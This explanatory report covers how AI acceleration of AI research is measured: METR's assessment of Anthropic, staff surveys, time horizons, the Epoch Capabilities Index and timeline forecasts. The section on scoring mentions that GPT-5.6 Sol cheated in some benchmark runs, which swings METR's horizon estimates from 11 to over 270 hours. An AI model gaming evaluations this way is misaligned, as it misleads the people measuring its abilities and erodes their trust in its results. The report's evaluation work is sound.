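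Even if the ratings are right, the 26% measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how much it contributes to progress. Claude might lead the most routine quarter of the work, or work that nobody would have done without it. Its share could also rise without speeding up research, if Claude takes as long as a person would and the person waits for the result. Still, a rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is large enough to be worth tracking, especially if outsiders could check a sample of the ratings.

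The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, offers a view of AI's share of discoveries. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, and every record comes with its code. According to 4o4 AI's summary of METR's analysis, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. As of April 2026, the official history credited AI agents with four records. People set nearly all of the records, though they may have had help from AI, which a list of winners wouldn't show.

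### Individual productivity

The simplest way to measure individual productivity is to ask people how much faster they work with AI. In a 2025 trial, described in IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*, METR showed that the answers can be badly wrong. METR recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. Each developer listed real tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

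The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster. They took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use it, but afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster. Randomly assigning which tasks allowed AI matters because developers might otherwise use it mainly on easy tasks, which would make it look more helpful than it is.

The 19% figure applies to experts using early-2025 tools on code they knew very well, so it is no guide to AI's effect in late 2026. The gap between what developers believed and what was measured is still a good reason to doubt self-reports. METR has since found such trials harder to run. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) discusses new data on developers, and METR is changing the trial design because time per task has become difficult to use as a measure. For instance, if a developer has several agents working on different tasks at once, it is unclear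 how much of an hour to count toward each task.

METR next surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Mercury's *METR’s latest AI survey says developers feel faster, but value is murkier* (2026) reports that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but put the gain in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. People may be using AI to do more low-priority tasks, which would raise their speed more than the value of what they produce. According to ClawdBytes (2026), respondents estimated that the gain in value had been 1.3 times a year earlier. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains, perhaps because they knew how much people overestimate such gains.

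OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months and, in a separate question, how much of its staff. The median answers were 30% of computing power and 40% of staff. If a team of ten would give up four people to keep its agents, six people with agents do about as much work as ten without, so each is about 1.7 times as productive. The answers are still opinions about a hypothetical trade, but such questions are harder to answer carelessly than direct questions about speed, and they give a much lower figure than many of those do.

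Output counts are another alternative to self-report, but they also need interpretation. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July 2026 note, METR's Thomas Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. In one simple model, code accounts for a third of the value of research and can partly make up for a lack of other inputs, so eight times the code gives 8^(1/3), or twice, the output. The gain is smaller if more code can't make up for other inputs, and we can't tell from the amount of merged code which assumption is right.

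METR has also criticised Anthropic for relying too heavily on a staff survey. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, partly because of what staff said in the survey about how they used the model. In May, METR (2026) replied that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before it could automate all of it.

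### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has also made the most thorough attempt to measure the speed-up of overall progress. Its staff examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and published their conclusions on 5 November. According to the commentator Zvi, who quotes the report at length, they had access to benchmark scores of unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, staff numbers, code output, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees.

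The main figure comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Based on everything it saw, METR also thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Some members of the team disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

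METR's figure depends on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 because it includes recent internal models.

The measured speedup also depends on where the faster period begins. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* analyzed figures Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April. If the faster period began with Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it began one model later, with Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points, a factor of 4.28. The larger factor rested on a single jump over two months. METR's estimate is more reliable because it had several more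 models to work with, but its wide interval is still appropriate.

#### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models, did not cause the acceleration. It estimates that the use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this number very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. On a simple reading, the pace is 90% faster than before, and AI accounts for about 70 of those 90 percentage points. The estimate of AI's share is less certain than the estimate of the pace, which can be calculated from a series of scores, because there is no comparable version of Anthropic that works without AI.

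Informal staff polls on Slack suggested a far larger effect. On average, employees said the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into their answers and because a productivity gain for one person does not mean an equal gain for the company.

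A 12-fold gain and a doubling of progress are compatible, however. As the table above shows, AI would double the overall pace if it made 55% of the work 12 times as fast. If it did this for only 30% of the work, the pace would rise by a factor of 1.4. METR therefore couldn't have determined from the poll which figure to expect.

#### Can outsiders check it?

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had also refused a few requests for data. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints the response of Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check but said that revealing what drives the speed-up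 would help competitors go faster too. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

METR's judgement is more credible than a company's description of itself because METR is independent. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. It has also contradicted Anthropic. In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. METR compared the public and private versions of that month's risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

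#### Why the estimate may be too high or too low

METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, gives reasons why the estimate could be too high or too low. It may be too high because AECI focuses on tasks with easily checked answers, and progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look faster by comparison. METR may also have given too little weight to causes other than AI.

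However, some growth rates had risen again shortly before the assessment ended, and AECI has sometimes understated how much difference a new model makes in practice. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 may be an example. According to Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on AECI, about a month's progress, but showed a big jump on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. He suspects that Anthropic built it for research and didn't bother with many of the general skills that raise an index score.

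METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop progress in the next 12 months. This is directly relevant to Naam's argument about diminishing returns. But METR changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as it got more detailed information, and it isn't confident in this conclusion. Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version, so outsiders can't compare it with Naam's data.

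### Why progress can double while agents fail at research

Agents reached only 35% of the human gain in Epoch AI's test and had both of their papers rejected in the shadow evaluations, but those tests took people out of the work. This partly explains how AI could still double the pace of research at Anthropic. Staff there told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. If a researcher chooses a good idea and AI writes the code and monitors the training runs, the project goes faster even though the AI couldn't have thought of the idea.

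The models and budgets also differed. The shadow evaluations used a model that was already public in July, while Anthropic's staff had unreleased ones. Companies can also use far more computing power for their own research than an outside tester can afford. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent usage a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 worth. The shadow evaluations allowed $3,000 for six days.

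The two kinds of evidence also concern different abilities. METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, and METR says it is less sure how far the acceleration extends to broader, less defined tasks, which are the kind the shadow evaluations tested. Anthropic could be getting much faster at raising scores on tasks that a program can mark while its models' judgement improves slowly.

If AI still depends on humans for research judgement, that judgement will limit how much further research can speed up. Suppose choosing ideas and interpreting results takes 30% of research time. AI that did everything else instantly would make research about 3.3 times as fast, and better coding could not speed it up further. Going faster would require AI to take over some of the judgement. Outsiders could test whether it can by repeating the shadow evaluations and the rediscovery test with each new model.

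## How are scores combined into a trend?

No single benchmark can show how AI has changed over several years, because scores go from near zero to near the maximum too quickly. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, the best score rose from 0.5% to 99.9% between March and September 2026. Older models would all have scored close to zero, and the newest all score near the top, so the benchmark can only distinguish between models from those few months.

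Researchers have two main ways to combine benchmarks that each cover a limited range of difficulty into one longer scale. METR rates every task by how long it takes a person, which gives very different tasks a common unit. Epoch AI uses the scores of models tested on several benchmarks to work out how much harder one benchmark is than another.

### Timing people on tasks

METR measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and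 writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, so that it runs about 30 times as fast.

Professionals with an average of about five years' experience spent more than 2,500 hours on over 800 attempts at these tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the time taken in successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the length instead.

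These people started each task without knowing the project. On a few of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A two-hour task would therefore take a new employee two hours, but a colleague who knows the project might need only a few minutes. The horizon also measures how difficult a task is, not how long a model works on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

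### From success rates to a horizon

Each model attempts every task several times, usually eight in the original study, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Success generally becomes rarer as tasks get longer. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped when task length is on a logarithmic scale:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, and gives less weight to tasks that closely resemble one another. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success rate p:

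horizon at p = h × (1 ÷ p − 1)^(1 ÷ β)

At 50%, the horizon is simply h. At 80%, it is h × (1 ÷ 4)^(1 ÷ β).

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's time horizon on the original tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The longer horizon is 10.7 times the shorter one, or 3.4 doublings, and the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1 between them. Dividing the natural logarithm of four (1.39) by 3.4 gives a slope of about 0.4 per doubling, so each time a task gets twice as long, the odds of success fall by about a third. (The β in the formula is about 0.58 because it uses the natural logarithm of task length instead of doublings.)

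| Length of task | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 20 hours | 30% |

Because the slope is so shallow, a small change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot. If the model had passed 55% of tasks of about five hours instead of 50%, and its odds of success had risen by the same factor at every other length, its horizon would have been 6.8 hours.

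At a model's 50% horizon, its success rate averages 50% across tasks but can vary widely from one task to another. Of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning GPT-5 would therefore help with only some of the tasks it failed.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) offers a simple explanation of why success falls with task length. If a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. The 80% horizon would then always be about a third of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, and for Opus 4.5 it was almost 11 times shorter, so a constant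 risk of error can't be the whole explanation. Models also fail some very short tasks that should be easy for them.

### How fast has the horizon grown?

In January 2026, METR replaced the original suite with a new suite of 228 tasks, which increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon, original tasks | 50% horizon, expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
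| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Not re-tested |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Not tested | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Not tested | At least 16 hours |

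Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of these horizons gives a doubling time. METR reported several doubling times in January, which vary with the starting year and the set of tasks. The last column converts the figures for the expanded suite into growth per year.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, expanded tasks | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
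| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The later starting years give shorter doubling times because recent models have improved faster. They also leave fewer models, so one unusually good or bad result counts for more. Changing the set of tasks also steepened the line, because the new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. METR did not re-test the models from before 2023, so the figure for the whole period combines old and new estimates. The choice of starting year can change the estimated growth from fourfold to 17-fold a year, so a doubling time is hard to interpret without it. By late 2026 the most common figure was about four months, or eightfold growth a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes that figure to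 the original chart, although Kwa and colleagues had found about seven months.

All the doubling times in the table also predate a correction to METR's fitting procedure. Until March 2026, the procedure penalized steep curves, which made every curve a little too flat and made the 50% horizons too long for strong models and too short for weak ones. According to METR (2026), removing the penalty reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less, so the true doubling times on these tasks are slightly longer than those in the table.

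### Running out of hard tasks

To find the task length at which a model starts to fail half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. By early 2026 it had very few left, and its *Progress Report* (2026) called even the expanded suite "nearly saturated". No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It estimated the length of the other 26, and its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length only about 80% of the time.

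*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. The upper limit is especially uncertain because a model that passes almost every task would get nearly the same results whether its horizon was 30 hours or 300. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the figure for Mythos Preview is a lower bound.

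Decisions that once hardly mattered can now change the result by hours. When METR counted Opus 4.6 as passing every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though this raised its scores. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the curve dropped more steeply and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. When METR left out the public tasks, the 50% horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because this removed a handful of machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

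How cheating is scored makes an even larger difference. In June 2026, METR estimated the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. The lowest figure counts cheating as failure. That is the most sensible choice for judging whether the model can be trusted with the work, but it may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to do the task properly. METR said none of the figures was robust.

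#### Is the trend more reliable than the horizons?

An error in the length of the horizons doesn't necessarily affect how fast they grow. If all the human times were twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon would be too long by the same factor, but the doubling time would not change. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues trusted the trend more than any single horizon.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, including the failed attempts that METR leaves out. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

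This reassurance does not apply to an error that grows with task length. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its fastest people, the long tasks would seem shorter than they are compared with the easy ones, and the measured growth would be too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects more broadly that the human times come from a very small and biased sample. That is a serious problem for estimating whether a model's horizon is two hours or five, but less serious for estimating the doubling time, unless the bias changes with task length.

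A doubling may also represent more progress at some points on the scale than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses the results of 26 AI systems to estimate the difficulty of each of 228 tasks, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty did rise steadily over most task lengths, but it hardly rose between about two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

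This seems to strengthen the evidence for a recent acceleration. The horizon grew 17-fold in the roughly two years between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while frontier models were crossing the easy stretch. It grew another 12-fold in the following year, on the harder stretch.

### Does the horizon apply outside the test?

METR's original tasks have clear goals, involve no other people, and can be marked by a program. Most office work is messier. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved on them at about the same rate as on the less messy ones. This is good evidence for the trend within the suite, but weaker evidence about ordinary jobs, because a program had to be able to mark even the messiest tasks.

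Horizons also depend on the kind of task. METR found them to be 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models were poor at interpreting images. An 8-hour horizon in programming therefore doesn't imply an 8-hour horizon in other kinds of work.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected to the excitement over Mythos Preview mainly because the headline figure requires only 50% success. He is right that METR still has enough hard tasks to measure an 80% horizon, which Naam puts at four hours for Mythos Preview in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. But METR has found that the 80% horizon depends heavily on failures at easy tasks, and that fitting other reasonable curves raises it by as much as 100% for recent models. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more short tasks, almost all of them faultless, because no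 model could reach 99% at any task length if 2% of the tasks were broken.

Naam compares the benchmark with AI companies' records of their own work. He calculates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and broken tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times newcomers, who, as Naam acknowledges, may take up to ten times as long as experts. The choice of 80% also matters. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, so their 50% horizon must be near two or three hours. As with Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon is around a tenth of the 50% horizon.

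Naam's more damaging finding is that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. A constant difference in units can't explain the slower growth. But five months is a short period, and the tasks researchers give their agents may get harder as the agents improve.

METR has since tested models on much longer and more open-ended tasks, and published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. One task was to design a new AI evaluation, and METR's staff did not consider any of the models' designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks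 are closer to the open-ended research that agents failed at in the shadow evaluations, but they depend on human graders, so the results lose some of the objectivity that made METR's original chart persuasive.

### Linking benchmarks through the models they share

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines a model's benchmark results into one score without needing any human times. The method resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different papers, and it assumes that each score depends on three numbers:

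expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope, a, is how sharply scores rise with capability. On a benchmark with a steep slope, models go from nearly zero to nearly full marks over a small range of capability. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores.

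Suppose an old model and a new model were never tested on the same benchmark, but a model released between them was tested on both the old model's benchmark and the new model's.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | Not tested |
| Middle | 88% | 12% |
| New | Not tested | 50% |

For simplicity, we set both slopes to 1 and the old model's capability to 0. The old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is also 0. The middle model scores 88% on it, which corresponds to a capability 2 points above the difficulty, so its capability is 2. It scores 12% on the hard benchmark, which corresponds to a capability 2 points below the difficulty, so the hard benchmark's difficulty is 4. The new model scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is also 4. We can then predict that the new model would score about 98% on the easy benchmark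 and the old model about 2% on the hard one.

The comparison depends entirely on the middle model. If its developer had trained it on some of the hard benchmark's answers and it had scored 27%, the hard benchmark would seem to have a difficulty of only 3. The new model would then drop from 4 to 3 without having changed. An index with many models and benchmarks has many such links, so one bad score distorts it less. The links are probably weakest at the frontier, where the hardest benchmarks are new and few older models score above zero on them.

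The result also depends on the slopes. If the easy benchmark had a slope of 2, a score of 88% would put the middle model only 1 point above the old one. The example assumes the slopes because four scores are too few to estimate them. Epoch AI can estimate them because each benchmark has scores from many models.

#### The index since 2023

The index has no natural zero or unit, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 (March 2023) at 125.8, o1 (December 2024) at 142.3, GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) at 167. These scores can shift slightly between editions of the index.

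In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024, at about 15 points a year, which implies roughly eight points a year before then. A September 2026 update put growth at 14 points a year since September 2024, so it has been fairly steady since it sped up. METR relied on Anthropic's version of the index in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

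Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon on METR's chart. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months. At eight points a year, it would double about every seven and a half months. These are close to the doubling times in METR's data for the later and earlier periods, respectively. The agreement is reassuring but only partly independent, because the rule itself comes from models that METR had tested.

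### What does one number hide?

A single score is a good summary only if models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others. Krakauer's study found that they largely do, though the general factor behind this correlation was weaker among the later models.

In an earlier study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) described the results better than one. The models are now very old, but the comparison shows that the number of factors depends on which tasks the researchers include.

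Kwa and colleagues also measured whether different models complete the same tasks, and found an average correlation of about 0.73 between two models. Much of what makes a task hard for one model therefore makes it hard for another, which is why a single scale of difficulty works. But that correlation leaves nearly half of the variation unexplained, so two models with the same horizon can still succeed at quite different tasks.

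Other single numbers show a very different trend over the same years. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed comparing models by log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of unseen text. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that this number hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over much of that time, Epoch AI's index rose by more than 20 points and METR's horizon went from minutes to hours. Perplexity did not reflect these gains because it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 came from later training and from models that reason before answering. Perplexity began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

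#### How a weak memory could disappear

Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero for long-term memory storage, but GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both results can be right because most benchmarks begin every question with an empty context window, so a model that retains nothing between sessions can still get full marks on a mathematics test.

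Adding a memory benchmark to the index would not necessarily reveal the weakness. If every model scored about 2% on it, the fitting procedure would assign the benchmark a very high difficulty. A score of 2% would then match the predicted score for every model, so none would lose points. If the scores varied but were unrelated to scores on other tests, the procedure would give the benchmark a slope near zero, and it would hardly affect the index. A bad memory would noticeably lower a model's score only if similar models remembered much better, and even then the memory benchmark would be only one of many in the index.

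If one model suddenly scored 60% on the memory benchmark while its other results stayed the same, its index would also rise only a little, even though flexible memory might be the canary capability that mattered most. METR's horizon can miss gains in memory too. A model needs to keep track of its work within a long task, but remembering earlier tasks doesn't help because each attempt starts afresh.

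Residuals, the differences between a model's actual scores and the scores the index predicts, are more useful for spotting such a change. In this example, the memory benchmark would have a residual of nearly 58 points. But when every model is equally bad at something, the residuals are all close to zero, so anyone watching for a canary would also have to look at the raw scores.

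## How do trends become forecasts of transformative AI?

To turn a trend into a date for transformative AI, a forecaster has to choose a target score at which AI would transform society and assume how the trend will continue until then. The forecaster also has to assume that a system with that score could do the corresponding work outside the test. Past scores provide some evidence about how the trend will continue, but very little about which score to choose or whether a system that reaches it could do the work.

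### From 16 hours to a work-year

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, makes the calculation simple. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, at 16 hours or more. Suppose that transformative AI requires a horizon of one work-year, or about 2,000 hours. That is 125 times as long, which takes about seven doublings:

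years needed = log₂(target ÷ present horizon) × days per doubling ÷ 365

If the doubling time is 89 days, METR's January figure for models since 2024, the seven doublings take 1.7 years and end in late 2027. If it is 207 days, close to the seven months that Kwa and colleagues first found, they take 3.9 years and end in early 2030. The table shows how the end date changes with the target, the success rate and the doubling time. The rows for 80% success start from Naam's figure of four hours for the same model.

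| Target | Doublings | 89 days each | Four months each | 207 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month at 50% | 3.4 | 0.8 years | 1.1 years | 1.9 years |
| One work-year at 50% | 7.0 | 1.7 years | 2.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Three work-years at 50% | 8.6 | 2.1 years | 2.9 years | 4.8 years |
| One work-year at 80% | 9.0 | 2.2 years | 3.0 years | 5.1 years |
| Three work-years at 80% | 10.6 | 2.6 years | 3.5 years | 6.0 years |

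Lowering the target from three work-years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, which brings the forecast date forward by less than five months at the fast pace and by about eleven months at the slow one. Even a threefold disagreement about the target therefore matters less here than the choice between the two doubling times.

The kind of task can matter more than either. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that 50% horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's suite, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from AI companies' own work. Compared with a forecast that starts from METR's suite, one that starts from the easily checked tasks needs about 4.3 fewer doublings, and one that starts from the companies' tasks needs up to 1.6 more. At four months per doubling, those last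 two forecasts are about two years apart.

Measurement errors also shift the forecast date. ErnestScribbler found that a plausible error in the human completion times could change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that a change in the task set slightly alters the quantity being estimated. When METR expanded its suite, GPT-5's measured horizon grew by more than half a doubling though the model had not changed, so a target chosen for the old suite may be too low for the new one.

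### Will the trend continue?

The table assumes a constant doubling time. If each doubling takes four months, seven take 28 months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, seven take 21 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. An infinite horizon means that the system has no task length at which its success rate drops to 50%. If each doubling takes 10% more time than the one before, seven take 38 months.

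*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year and attributes much of it to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. Developers could expand this training very quickly while it used a small share of their computing power, but once it uses a large share, it can grow only as fast as their total computing power. The post therefore predicted that growth would slow in 2026 and return to seven-month doublings in 2027, though its median estimate of the time to AGI was still about three years.

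In the comments, one reader argued that the 80% horizon had returned to its slower trend, while the 50% horizon had not. Another pointed out that some METR staff suspected the recent 50% estimates were noisy. If the gap between the two horizons keeps growing, a forecaster can't simply add two doublings for the higher success rate.

The latest evidence also differs between companies. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 16.4 points a year from August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 on Epoch AI's own version. That is only 17% faster, and the two figures cover different models and periods. If AI is already making AI research much faster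 everywhere, OpenAI's figure should probably be higher.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* makes a more basic objection to all such trends. A model with a higher score is probably better, but the score doesn't show how much better, because a small step on a benchmark may reflect a huge gain in ability or almost none. A straight line on the chart therefore doesn't imply steady progress in anything that matters. This is a bigger problem for index points than for time horizons, because an hour of work has a meaning outside the test, although Fithian showed that hours are also an imperfect scale.

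### The AI Futures Project's models

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has tried several ways to connect trends to real work. In April 2025, it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) describes it as a story with a choice of endings, with numerical forecasts in the appendices.

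One of those forecasts started from a benchmark milestone and added the estimated time to close the remaining gaps. The group first estimated when AI would match the best human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems from METR. It then listed what a system might still lack, such as the ability to handle very large programs, to work without constant feedback, or to do the job cheaply and quickly enough. It estimated how long developers would need to close each gap, then shortened the total because better AI would speed up their research. For example, if AI passed the milestone in mid-2026 and the gaps would take 24 months to close at the current pace, research that went 1.5 times as fast on average would close them in 16 months, by late 2027.

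This method forces forecasters to spell out how a test differs from a job, which a simple extrapolation omits. But they have to guess the size of most of these gaps, and they may miss gaps that nobody has noticed yet.

The group's next version, the AI Futures Model, used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) would produce an Automated Coder. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* lowered the estimate of the time horizons' current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one, because he was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6.

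If ten doublings had remained, the faster doubling time and lower target would have shortened the wait from 55 months to about 34. In the full model, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He based the faster doubling time on data but the lower target on his impression of one model.

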